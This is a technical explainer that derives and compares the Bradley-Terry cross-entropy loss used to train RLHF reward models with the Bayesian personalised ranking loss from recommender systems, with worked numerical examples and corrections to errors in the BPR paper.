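# Cross-entropy and Bayesian personalised ranking as losses for reward models, and what each assumes about the feedback

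## How do choices between two answers become a score?

A reward model is a trained function that gives an AI system's output a single number, meant to track how much people would like that output. Developers want this score because people can often recognise good behaviour, such as a faithful summary or a clean backflip by a simulated robot, without being able to write a formula for it. Usually, annotators compare two outputs for the same task and pick the one they prefer. Developers then adjust the function until its scores match those picks as well as possible.

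A loss is a formula that measures how well the scores match the picks. Its value is large when they disagree and small when they agree. Cross-entropy is the standard loss for reward models in language-model training. Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) does a very similar job in recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. Both losses turn two scores into a probability with the same formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general.

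### The training loop

Most reward models are built for use in a larger procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. They cut pairs of one- to two-second clips from the behaviour of their policy, the network that chooses the actions. Contractors picked the better clip of each pair, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a reward model to the picks collected so far, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the policy to raise its predicted reward. These processes ran at the same time, so there was a continuing supply of new behaviour to compare. The method was appealing because it needed little human feedback. Contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment,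 and about an hour of human time was enough for novel behaviours such as the backflip.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applies the same basic method to language models. Annotators first write example answers, which the developers use to train a starting model. Annotators then compare several outputs for the same prompt (the text a user types in), and the developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The team hired about 40 contractors, and the data for the reward model covered 33,000 prompts.

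This is now only one part of how developers finish a language model, a stage that Lambert (2026) calls "post-training" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He also includes instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. But he still treats the Bradley-Terry reward model as the common default when the target is human preference.

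Christiano and colleagues found that people could give comparisons more easily than numerical scores in some domains, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning preferences. But a comparison doesn't include a score, so turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how scores lead to choices.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose that every output has a strength, a positive number, and that strengths decide how often each output wins. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the Bradley-Terry model gives

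P(A preferred to B) = a / (a + b).

An output of strength 3 beats an output of strength 1 three times in four. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network whose output can be any number, so reward modelling works with their logarithms. Let the score of A be the natural logarithm of a, and likewise for B, and write d for the score difference, A's score minus B's. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by a leaves 1 / (1 + b/a), and b/a equals e^(-d). So

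P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(-d)).

The function on the right, the sigmoid, turns any score difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a difference of 3 gives about 0.953, and a difference of -3 gives about 0.047. The curve flattens at both ends without reaching 0 or 1.

The score difference d is also the log odds in favour of A, so when d = 1 the odds are e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Elo odds are 10 raised to the power of the rating gap divided by 400, so a score difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

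People may not actually choose this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the model "deliberately minimal" and treats it as a local approximation to a more complex process. Among other things, the model assumes that annotators make errors in a specific way. It is adequate for now because its formula is simple and gives every possible pick a probability.

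### From probabilities to a loss

The loss on a single preference pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual pick. Take a reward model that scores A one point above B, so that d = 1 and the predicted probability of A is 0.731. If the annotator picked A, the loss is -log(0.731) = 0.313. If the annotator picked B, the formula had given that pick only 0.269, and the loss is 1.313. The two losses differ by exactly 1, which is d, and this holds for any score difference: a model that backs A by five points pays five more when the annotator picks B than when the annotator picks A. (Annotators may also declare a tie, which calls for a label that divides its weight between the two outputs.)

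The logarithm comes from maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B, and 73 pick A. Any proposed score difference d gives each pick a probability, and if the picks are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of all 100. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the minus sign means that minimising the loss maximises the probability.

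For this record, the average loss is 0.693 at d = 0, 0.583 at d = 1, and 0.667 at d = 2. It is lowest at d = log(73/27), about 0.995, where the predicted probability is exactly 0.73. The fitted score difference therefore reflects both which answer won the vote and by how much.

Lambert warns that maximising the average probability of the picks is a different objective from maximising their average log-probability. In the same record, the average probability that the formula gives to the 100 picks is about 0.61 at d = 1 and about 0.71 at d = 3, and it approaches 0.73 as d keeps growing. A developer who maximised it would therefore get a model that gives A a probability close to 1, even though 27 people preferred B. The logarithm prevents this because the penalty for a pick grows without limit as the probability the model gives it approaches zero.

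### The arbitrary zero point

Only d enters the formula. Add 100 to every score and every difference stays as it was, along with every probability and the loss. So the data cannot settle where zero lies, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. (The unit is a different matter. Doubling all the scores moves a prediction of 0.731 to 0.881, and the loss changes with it.)

Developers handle this by choosing which score counts as zero. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread. The InstructGPT team added a constant so that the answers their annotators had written scored zero on average.

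When both outputs in every pair answer the same prompt, a different constant can be added to each prompt's scores without changing the difference within any pair. For example, if the two answers to one prompt score 4 and 3, and the two answers to another score 1 and -1, adding 6 to both scores for the second prompt makes them 7 and 5. The differences are still 1 and 2, so no same-prompt comparison could distinguish the old scores from the new ones. But both answers to the first prompt, which used to score higher than those to the second, now score lower.

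*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of training a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, defines two reward functions as equivalent when the difference between them depends only on the prompt. It shows that equivalent functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the usual RLHF objective, which includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. That policy weights each answer by its probability under the starting model times an exponential of its score, then divides by the total for that prompt. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt multiplies every weight by the same factor, and the division removes it.

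The lack of a fixed zero does no harm in principle for the purpose RLHF was built around, but it matters when someone uses the scores for something else. *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on selecting responses across prompts, goes through the cases. A shift shared by all answers to a prompt has no effect on comparing two of those answers or picking the best of n. It also cancels when ranking several policies by their mean score on identical prompts. But if a developer pools answers to many prompts and keeps the top fraction, perhaps as training data, the shift changes which answers are kept. In the example above, it changes which prompt's answers make up the top two of the four. A trained network does give each prompt a particular level, but no annotator judged that level. It comes from the network's starting weights and whatever regularities it shares across prompts.

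### Many players, few matches

Bradley and Terry's formula clearly suits tournaments, where a limited set of players meet repeatedly. Reward modelling looks quite different. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a chatbot arena, a public contest in which people compare answers from rival language models. The arena it describes had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. Each model is a player, each comparison is a match, and the only task is to find 130 scores.

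In reward modelling, each output is a player that typically plays only one match. N outputs then give N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random matches takes on the order of N log N. Ignoring constant factors, the arena needs about 630 comparisons and has thousands of times that many, while 80,000 outputs need roughly 900,000 and would get only 40,000 from one match each. The isolation of the pairs is a worse problem than the shortfall, because two outputs that have been compared only with each other cannot be ranked against the rest. A table of scores for old outputs also would not help with the new ones that the policy writes during training.

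A response can be compared more than once. The InstructGPT annotators ranked between 4 and 9 responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, with each response in several of them. These pairs are far from independent evidence. When the team shuffled them into one big data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting its training pairs at the expense of new ones, so the team processed all the pairs from one prompt together. Even with several comparisons per response, no pair connects responses to different prompts.

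The method works because developers fit one function, with the same parameters for all outputs, that computes a score from an output's features, instead of estimating each score separately. Sports analysts do something similar when they rate a new team by its line-up or funding before it has played. In the simplest case, which Sun and colleagues trace back to Springall (1973), the score is a weighted sum of features, and fitting it amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two outputs' features. If annotators keep preferring the answer that addresses the question directly, the weight on directness rises and every direct answer scores higher, including those that nobody has compared. The weighted sum also gives another way to see why the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. A feature of the prompt alone, such as its topic, has the same value for both answers,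 so it drops out of the difference and the comparisons provide no evidence about its weight.

In a modern reward model, the features come from a language model. In the common design Lambert describes, the language model processes the prompt and output together, and a small linear layer turns its internal representation at the last token (the last word or piece of a word) into one number. That representation already encodes a great deal about the text, which is presumably why the reward model can learn so much from such sparse comparisons.

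Sun and colleagues show theoretically that the differences between a network's scores approach the true reward differences as comparisons accumulate, so the network recovers the true reward up to an added constant. Their result assumes that picks follow the Bradley-Terry model, the true reward varies smoothly with the features, few compared pairs have a preference probability near 0 or 1, and training brings a suitably sized network close to its minimum loss.

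The result is reassuring but limited. The theorem assumes fixed features, whereas developers usually keep training the language model that produces them. As data grows, its error bound also shrinks more slowly for longer feature vectors. With a couple of thousand features, the bound is close to useless at any realistic quantity of data, unless the true reward is extremely smooth. And since the guarantee is an average over the kind of pairs in the data, training on same-prompt pairs should still leave each prompt's zero point undetermined.

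Comparisons between answers to different prompts would close that gap, and Sun and colleagues argue for collecting them. In their experiments, such pairs produced better reward models than same-prompt pairs did, especially when the two answers to a prompt were very similar. But their annotator was another reward model with noise added. That model could compare an answer about tax with a poem, but it is less clear what a person would mean by preferring one to the other.

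## What is the cross-entropy loss, and what kinds of judgement can it use?

An annotator who compares two outputs does not always pick one. Christiano and colleagues also let their contractors call two clips equally good or say that they could not compare them. The negative log probability of the pick works as a loss only if there is a pick. The cross-entropy loss can also handle a tie, because it replaces the pick with a label that can split its weight between the two outputs.

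### The label and the formula

Each judgement in their database is a triple (A, B, μ). A and B are the clips, and the label μ consists of two numbers, μ(A) and μ(B), that add up to 1. If the contractor preferred A, then μ(A) = 1 and μ(B) = 0. If the clips were equally good, both numbers are 0.5. If the contractor could not compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out of the database. The loss is

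loss = -Σ [ μ(A) log P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) log P(B preferred to A) ],

where Σ adds up the bracket over all the triples. P is the Bradley-Terry probability, the sigmoid of the score difference d. The reward model gives a reward to each time step, and a clip's score is the sum of those rewards, so a stumble at the start of a clip counts as much as one at the end. (The researchers' full version also assumed that contractors answer at random 10% of the time, and it added an L2 penalty and averaged several reward models.) Later work usually divides the sum by the number of pairs, which changes the size of the loss but not the scores that minimise it.

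When one clip has all the weight, one of the two terms is zero and the other is the usual loss for a single choice. The weight can also be split between the clips. For example, if 73 of 100 annotators picked A, a single record with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 gives the same average loss as 100 separate records.

### How each pair pulls on the scores

Training changes the reward model's parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it helps to know the slope of the loss as d changes. Write p for the predicted probability of A and m for the label's weight on A. The loss on one pair is -m log p - (1 - m) log(1 - p). As d rises, log p changes at the rate 1 - p and log(1 - p) changes at the rate -p. The slope of the loss is therefore

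-m(1 - p) + (1 - m)p = p - m,

the predicted probability minus the label. A negative slope means that training widens the gap in A's favour, and a positive slope means that it moves the scores the other way.

| d | p | Loss if A won | Slope if A won | Loss for a tie | Slope for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | -0.953 | 1.549 | -0.453 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | -0.500 | 0.693 | 0 |
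| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | -0.269 | 0.813 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | -0.047 | 1.549 | 0.453 |

Suppose the annotator preferred A to B. If the reward model already scores A three points higher, the pair has almost no effect on training. If the model scores A three points lower, the gradient with respect to the score difference is about 20 times as large. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the annotator's label, including pairs the annotator labelled by mistake. The size of this gradient never exceeds 1, however wrong the model is. For a tie, training moves the two scores closer together, whichever is higher, and the size of the gradient stays below 0.5.

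A video clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards at each time step, so training pushes all of those rewards equally. If a simulated robot stumbles during a winning clip, the reward for stumbling goes up too, and the model has to learn from other clips that stumbling is bad. This may be part of why Christiano and colleagues found longer clips significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. With very short clips, contractors spent much of their time understanding the situation, so they tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time still grew in proportion to length.

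### Ties and incomparable pairs

At d = 1, the loss for a tie is half of 0.313 plus half of 1.313, or 0.813. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, when the scores are equal. This minimum is the entropy of the label, a measure of how evenly the label's weight is divided, so it doesn't indicate a bad fit.

Ties carry information. In some of the Atari experiments, a program replaced the contractors and compared clips by their true game rewards. It often declared a tie because neither clip had earned any reward. Christiano and colleagues considered these ties significantly informative, as long as they were not too common. This condition makes sense because a reward model could fit a data set containing only ties by giving every clip the same score.

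However, the half-and-half label has the same effect as two records with opposite winners, each with half the weight, so the loss treats one person who finds two answers equally good like two people who strongly disagree. The Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes and cannot predict how often people will declare a tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "no ties" first among the model's limitations. Even so, a soft label spares annotators from having to invent a preference.

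A more thorough fix is to treat a tie as a third outcome. In the version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, A wins with probability a / (a + kb) and B wins with probability b / (b + ka), where a and b are the strengths of the two outputs and k is a number above 1. The remaining probability goes to a tie. With k = 5, two equally strong outputs tie two times in three. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, trains its reward model with a three-outcome loss of this kind, also with k = 5. It argues that the winner-only loss often gives tied videos sizeably different scores, while the three-outcome loss keeps their scores close and preserves large differences for clear wins. A half-and-half label would also pull the scores of tied videos together, so this argument is stronger against discarding ties than against soft labels.

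Pairs that people cannot compare are harder to deal with. If they are left out, they don't affect training, but the reward model will still score both outputs and predict a preference between them, based entirely on what it learned from other pairs.

This may be reasonable in some cases. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of choice in which people may abstain, so the probabilities of picking A and picking B can add up to less than 1. One of its examples is a poll on two possible keynote speakers with very different profiles. Some voters might decline to choose, but a chain of intermediate candidates, each easy to compare with the next, could connect the two speakers. Comparisons along such a chain can support a ranking of the two. However, the theory assumes as an axiom that these chains exist, and a developer who drops incomparable pairs has no guarantee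 that the remaining data contain one.

### The form for a single winner

Now suppose that every pair has a clear winner. Write d for the winner's score minus the loser's. The label's weight on the winner is 1, and the cross-entropy on the pair reduces to

loss = -log(sigmoid(d)) = log(1 + e^(-d)).

Lambert notes that both expressions appear in the literature and are equivalent. The second shows more clearly how the loss behaves. When d is large and positive, e^(-d) is tiny and the loss is close to zero. When d is large and negative, the loss is close to the absolute value of d, so it is about 5.007 for a pair in which the model scores the rejected answer five points above the chosen one. The loss takes one line of code, which subtracts the scores of the rejected answers from those of the chosen ones, applies the log-sigmoid, averages the results and flips the sign. Language-model developers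 typically score a whole answer once, so there is no sum over time steps.

The Bradley-Terry objective is the standard form in 2026. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the most common objective, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default for pairwise preference data. It is also used outside general-purpose chatbots. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses it to train small language models of roughly 0.5 to 2 billion parameters to judge tutoring responses.

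*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still writes out the older two-term formula in full, and fits a separate reward model to each user. But its label can only be 0 or 1, so one term is always zero and the loss is the log-sigmoid again. The data do not include ties, although the formula could represent them. According to Lambert, developers most commonly reduce ratings or strengths of preference to a chosen and a rejected answer, which discards the finer judgements.

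The formula doesn't require the winner to reflect a person's taste. A developer can pair a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one and call the correct one the winner. The two sides also don't have to be different outputs. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that training on ordinary preference pairs can damage a model's ability to check an image against its prompt. HPSv3, a widely used reward model, scored about 10 percentage points higher than its starting model at predicting human preferences, but about 13 points lower on tests of visual understanding.

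Their explanation is that two images for the same prompt usually differ in style as well as accuracy, so a reward model can do well by learning style. They therefore built pairs with one image and two prompts, only one of which describes the image correctly, so that style could not separate the two sides. A reward model trained on a mix of these and ordinary pairs improved image generation on a benchmark of complicated prompts by an average of 4.0% when it picked the best of several images, and by 5.5% when it supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. They used the same loss throughout, so the gain came from the choice of comparisons.

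### Rankings

A person who has read several answers to one prompt can rank them all, which is quicker than judging every pair separately. A ranking of K answers gives K(K - 1)/2 pairs, since each answer can be paired with K - 1 others and this counts every pair twice. The loss treats each pair as a win for the higher-ranked answer.

Suppose four answers start with equal scores. Each of the six pairs pulls its winner's score up by 0.5 and its loser's score down by 0.5. The top answer wins three pairs, and the second wins two and loses one. Averaged over the six pairs, the net pulls from the best answer to the worst are 0.25 up, 0.083 up, 0.083 down and 0.25 down, so training starts to spread the scores out evenly, in the right order.

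Pairs of this kind caused the InstructGPT team's overfitting problem. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that, after shuffling, each answer in a ranking of K could take part in K - 1 separate updates, or eight for a ranking of nine. The team's reward models already tended to overfit after one pass through the data, and shuffling the pairs repeated the same answers several times within that pass. When the team put all the pairs from one prompt into a single batch element, the pairs contributed to one update together, and the reward model predicted new comparisons much better. This also took less computation, because the model processed each of the nine answers once instead of running again for each of the 36 pairs.

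The team also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs. Otherwise, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

Even when batched, the pairs from one ranking are not independent, because if A is above B and B is above C, A must be above C. Four answers make six pairs, and six independent picks can come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are consistent rankings. The pairwise loss multiplies the probabilities of all six picks as if they were independent, so it gives any particular ranking of four equally good answers a probability of 1/64 when it should be 1/24.

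The Plackett-Luce model avoids this by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best answer out of four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. Lambert mentions that the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used a loss based on it. With only two answers, the model is the same as Bradley-Terry.

### Why the probabilities match the frequencies

When 73 of 100 annotators picked A, the loss was lowest at a predicted probability p of 0.73. More generally, if a share f of annotators would pick A, the average of m is f, so the average slope is p - f. This is negative when p is below f and positive when p is above f, so the expected loss is lowest when p equals f.

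Zhou and colleagues define a loss as proper if no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher one. Cross-entropy is strictly proper. In the same example, the expected loss is 0.699 for a prediction of 0.9 and 0.693 for a prediction of 0.5, so a model that is right about the winner but badly overconfident does slightly worse than one that gives both outcomes equal probability.

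*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) puts the same result in terms of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The expected loss is the entropy of the human labels plus the KL divergence from those labels to the model's predictions. Training can reduce only the divergence. In the example, the entropy is 0.583, and a prediction of 0.5 adds a divergence of 0.110.

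The cross-entropy loss depends on the size of the score gap in each pair as well as the order, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* leaves out when it describes the objective as only requiring the reward model to rank pairs correctly. A model can rank every pair correctly by tiny margins and still have a loss close to 0.693. This is a good reason to follow *From Approximation to Emergence* in checking a reward model's calibration on new pairs (whether its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies) as well as how often it picks the winner.

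Cross-entropy isn't the only proper loss. The squared error between the predicted probability p and the label m is also proper, but its slope is 2(p - m)p(1 - p), which is nearly zero when the model is confidently wrong. If A won and the model scored A three points behind, the slope has size 0.086 for squared error and 0.953 for cross-entropy. In cross-entropy, the derivative of the logarithm cancels the sigmoid's factor of p(1 - p), so the slope is steepest for the worst mistakes.

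The guarantee also depends on the reward model being able to match every frequency at once. Suppose that A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Scores that match both frequencies imply that A beats C about 88% of the time. If people actually prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no set of scores fits all three pairs, and minimising the loss produces a compromise between them. The frequencies also record only what annotators picked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that an annotator may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. If annotators do this, a proper loss trains the reward model to do the same.

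### Comparisons or absolute scores?

If one clip earned 90 points and another earned 40, the scores show which was better, but knowing only which was better doesn't reveal the scores. Christiano and colleagues tested whether this missing information matters by fitting some reward models to the true total reward of each clip, using squared error, and others to comparisons. The labels came from the tasks' own reward functions, with 700 labels per run on simulated robots and 5,500 on Atari games.

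On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than totals, even though the totals contained strictly more information. The researchers thought this was probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. Squared error is very sensitive to size, so a few large totals can dominate training. Predicting 80 for a total of 100 adds 400 to the loss, while predicting 0 for a total of 1 adds only 1. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the difference between the two predicted totals never exceeds 1 in size. On Atari, the researchers had clipped the rewards so that the model effectively had to predict only their sign, which removed the problem. There the two methods performed quite differently from game to game, and neither was consistently better.

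No person gave a numerical rating in this experiment, so it compares two ways of fitting perfect information. The main argument for asking people to compare was instead that they are more consistent when they compare than when they give scores, especially on the robot tasks and on new behaviours such as the backflip. If people gave the ratings, their inconsistency would add to the difficulty of fitting large and small totals together.

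Some absolute judgements, such as whether a maths answer is correct, are easy to make consistently, and cross-entropy can use them without any pairs. An outcome reward model, as Lambert calls it, applies the sigmoid to a single output's score, treats the result as the probability that the answer is correct, and compares it with a label of 1 or 0. The zero point is then no longer arbitrary, since a score of zero means an even chance of being correct. This approach requires a standard of correctness, which a request for a poem lacks.

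## What is Bayesian personalised ranking, and how is its loss derived?

An online shop that wants to recommend products usually has a record of what each customer bought, but not of which of two products they preferred or what they disliked. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) addressed this problem in *BPR*, a paper first presented at a conference in 2009. Their method constructs comparisons from the purchases and fits scores to them with the log-sigmoid.

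Purchases, clicks and viewing times are implicit feedback: developers infer preferences from what people do. Web servers log this behaviour anyway, so it is much easier to collect than ratings. But it contains only positive cases, so the reason for a missing purchase is unclear. A customer who has not bought a kettle may have no use for one, or may buy one next week.

### Why not label everything else 0?

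If a developer ignores the gaps and trains only on the purchases, the model can fit its data by predicting a purchase for every customer and every product, as Chen and Lin (2024) explain in *One-Class Matrix Factorization*.

The usual approach was to label each purchase 1 and everything else 0, and to train a model to predict the labels. Rendle and colleagues object that the items labelled 0 are the ones the shop will later need to rank, since it wants to recommend things the customer doesn't have yet. A model that fits the labels perfectly predicts 0 for all of these items, so it cannot rank them. In their view, models trained this way produce rankings only because something, such as an L2 penalty, prevents a perfect fit.

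### From purchases to triples

Take a shop with two customers and four products:

| | Kettle | Teapot | Lamp | Rug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | bought | bought | – | – |
| Ben | – | – | bought | – |

BPR assumes that each customer prefers every item they bought to every item they did not. Each of these preferences becomes a triple (user, observed item, unobserved item). Ann's purchases give four triples: (Ann, kettle, lamp), (Ann, kettle, rug), (Ann, teapot, lamp) and (Ann, teapot, rug). Ben's single purchase gives three, which rank the lamp above each of the other products.

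No triple compares Ann's kettle with her teapot, because she bought both, or the lamp with the rug, because she bought neither. The shop has to rank the lamp and the rug for her. Labelling both 0 would train the model to score them equally, whereas the triples leave their order open. Rendle and colleagues consider this a main advantage of their approach.

The advantage is smaller than it sounds, though. The lamp and the rug play the same role in Ann's triples, so a model with a separate, free score for each customer and product would give them the same score under an L2 penalty. Such a model cannot rank them under BPR either. Any order between them has to come from other customers' behaviour, through parameters those customers share with Ann.

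### The derivation

Write Θ for the model's parameters. Each user has a true ranking of all the items, which nobody observes in full, and the aim is to find the parameters that are most probable given those rankings. Bayes' rule gives

p(Θ | rankings) ∝ p(rankings | Θ) × p(Θ).

The left side is the posterior, the probability of the parameters given the data. The right side contains the likelihood, which is the probability of the rankings given the parameters, and the prior, which is the probability of the parameters before seeing any data. The symbol ∝ means the two sides differ only by a factor that does not depend on Θ.

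The likelihood is still defined over whole rankings of perhaps thousands of items. Rendle and colleagues assume that users act independently of each other, so the likelihood becomes a product with one factor per user. They also assume that a user's ordering of any pair of items is independent of her ordering of every other pair, which splits each user's factor into one factor per pair.

A proper ranking is total (of any two items, the user prefers one or the other) and antisymmetric (she never prefers both). So "Ann prefers the kettle to the lamp" and "Ann does not prefer the lamp to the kettle" describe the same event, and the likelihood needs only one factor for it. Pairs without an inferred preference contribute nothing. This leaves one factor per triple:

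p(rankings | Θ) = Π p(u prefers i to j | Θ),

where Π multiplies over all triples (u, i, j).

Let x(u, i) be the model's score for item i and user u, and let d = x(u, i) - x(u, j). The next assumption is that each factor, the probability that u prefers i to j, is the sigmoid of d. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, except that every user has their own scores.

Rendle and colleagues introduce the sigmoid to guarantee a total order, but the sigmoid alone does not ensure transitivity, which a total order also requires. At that point in the paper, its input is an arbitrary function of a user and two items, which could rank the kettle above the lamp, the lamp above the rug and the rug above the kettle. Transitivity follows only when they later define the input as a difference between two scores. If the kettle scores above the lamp and the lamp above the rug, the kettle must score above the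 rug.

Finally, the prior is a Gaussian (normal) distribution centred on zero, with the same variance s² for every parameter and no correlation between them. Its logarithm is a constant minus ||Θ||²/(2s²), where ||Θ||² is the sum of the squared parameters. Taking the logarithm of the whole posterior and dropping the constants gives the criterion that training maximises:

BPR-OPT = Σ log(sigmoid(x(u, i) - x(u, j))) - λ||Θ||², with λ = 1/(2s²).

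Flipping the sign turns this into a loss to minimise. The first part of that loss is the formula used to train reward models when each pair has one winner.

Suppose the model gives Ann's kettle a score of 2, her teapot 0, the lamp 1 and the rug -1. The score differences in her four triples are 1 (kettle over lamp), 3 (kettle over rug), -1 (teapot over lamp) and 1 (teapot over rug). Their losses are 0.313, 0.049, 1.313 and 0.313, which add up to 1.988. About two thirds of this comes from the one triple that the model orders wrongly.

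The least plausible assumption is that the pairs are independent. Ann made two purchases, but the likelihood treats them as four separate pieces of evidence. In one of the paper's data sets, from a real shop, 426,612 purchases and 4,000 products produce up to about 1.7 billion triples. Taken literally, a likelihood with that many factors would overwhelm almost any prior. Rendle and colleagues instead chose the strength of the penalty by trying different values, and they looked for a single best set of parameters without computing its uncertainty. The method is therefore Bayesian more in its derivation than in its use.

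### A slip in the prior

The paper sets the variance of the prior to λ and writes the penalty as λ||Θ||², but a variance of λ gives a penalty weight of 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.01, the stated prior would imply a weight of 50, which is 5,000 times the weight in the printed criterion. Increasing λ would also let parameters move further from zero under the stated prior, whereas it holds them closer in the printed criterion.

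*Personalized Ranking for Recommender Systems*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, corrects this error by giving the prior a precision (one divided by the variance) of 2λ. The criterion doesn't need to change, so the error matters mainly to someone who wants to choose λ from a belief about the size of the parameters.

### The link to AUC

The derived loss is closely related to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure of ranking quality. For one user, AUC is the share of pairs of observed and unobserved items in which the model scores the observed item higher. Random scores get 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1. In the example, the model orders three of Ann's four pairs correctly, so her AUC is 0.75.

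AUC and the BPR criterion sum over the same triples, but AUC counts a triple as 1 if d is above zero and as 0 otherwise. This step function has zero gradient on both sides of its jump, so gradient-based training can't optimise it. Researchers had often replaced it with a sigmoid, which has a similar shape. BPR instead uses the logarithm of the sigmoid, which follows from the likelihood.

BPR also differs from the average AUC in weighting every triple equally rather than every user. In a shop with 4,000 products, a customer with 100 purchases has 390,000 triples and a customer with 10 has 39,900, so the first customer has nearly ten times as much influence on the BPR criterion.

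An exercise in Dive into Deep Learning makes the connection between BPR loss and AUC precise. The loss divided by log 2 is at least 1 for any triple in the wrong order and above zero for any triple in the right order, so its average is never smaller than the share of wrongly ordered triples. For Ann, this upper bound is 0.717, while the true share is 0.25. A very low BPR loss therefore guarantees a high AUC, but a moderate loss gives only a weak lower bound on AUC.

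A high AUC may not be what a shop needs. Rendle's later overview, *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021), points out that AUC rewards moving a relevant item from position 1,000 to 991 exactly as much as moving it from position 10 to 1. Customers rarely look past the top of a list, so only the second change is likely to matter. A common alternative is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit for higher positions. If the only relevant item has rank r, NDCG is 1/log₂(1 + r). Moving the item from 10 to 1 raises NDCG from 0.289 to 1, while moving it from 1,000 to 991 raises it by about 0.0001.

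### Training on random triples

With more than a billion triples, computing the full gradient before every parameter update is impractical. Rendle and colleagues instead use stochastic gradient ascent, which updates the parameters after each triple. Training converges poorly if it goes through the data user by user, because this produces long runs of triples with the same customer and the same purchase. Their algorithm, LearnBPR, therefore picks every triple at random, with replacement. On the shop data it converged much faster than the user-by-user order, and the number of steps it needed was usually proportional to the number of purchases, which are far fewer than the triples.

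Each step should change the parameters as follows, where α is the step size, p is the predicted probability of the triple's preference, and λ has absorbed a factor of 2:

Θ ← Θ + α[(1 - p) × (gradient of d) - λΘ].

The data term widens the gap between the two items' scores with strength 1 - p, the same as cross-entropy with a single winner. The penalty term shrinks the parameters towards zero.

The paper prints +λΘ instead of -λΘ, which would push the parameters away from zero. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the correct penalty multiplies a parameter by 0.999 at each step, while the printed one multiplies it by 1.001. Over 10,000 steps, the printed penalty alone would make the parameter about 22,000 times as large. The error seems to come from mixing up two sign conventions. In the paper's gradient formula, the data term has the sign for minimising a loss, but the penalty has the sign for maximising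 the criterion. The paper's rule for full gradient steps subtracts this gradient, so the data term ends up with the correct sign but the penalty does not.

Even with the sign corrected, the algorithm differs from BPR-OPT because it applies the penalty at every step, while BPR-OPT counts it once for the whole data set. The same λ therefore acts much more strongly in the algorithm. This stronger penalty partly makes up for counting every triple as separate evidence.

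### How the model fills in the missing pairs

BPR works with any model that gives a score to a user and an item. The paper's main choice is matrix factorisation, which represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers, or features. The score is the sum of the products of matching features:

x(u, i) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + wₖhₖ,

where the w's belong to the user, the h's belong to the item, and k is the number of features. Nobody decides in advance what the features mean.

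Suppose Ann's features are (1, 1), the kettle's are (1, 0) and the lamp's are (0, 1). Both products score 1 for her, so d = 0 and 1 - p = 0.5. Training draws the triple (Ann, kettle, lamp), with a step size of 0.1 and no penalty. Ann's features move towards the kettle's and away from the lamp's, to (1.05, 0.95). The kettle's move towards Ann's, to (1.05, 0.05), and the lamp's move away from hers, to (-0.05, 0.95). The kettle now scores 1.15 for Ann and the lamp 0.85.

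This step also changed both products' scores for Ben, because each product has a single set of features used for all customers. This sharing lets the model rank the lamp against the rug for Ann. If many people who bought kettles also bought rugs, training gives those customers features similar to Ann's and moves the rug's features towards theirs. The rug's score for Ann then rises, although none of her triples ranks it above another product.

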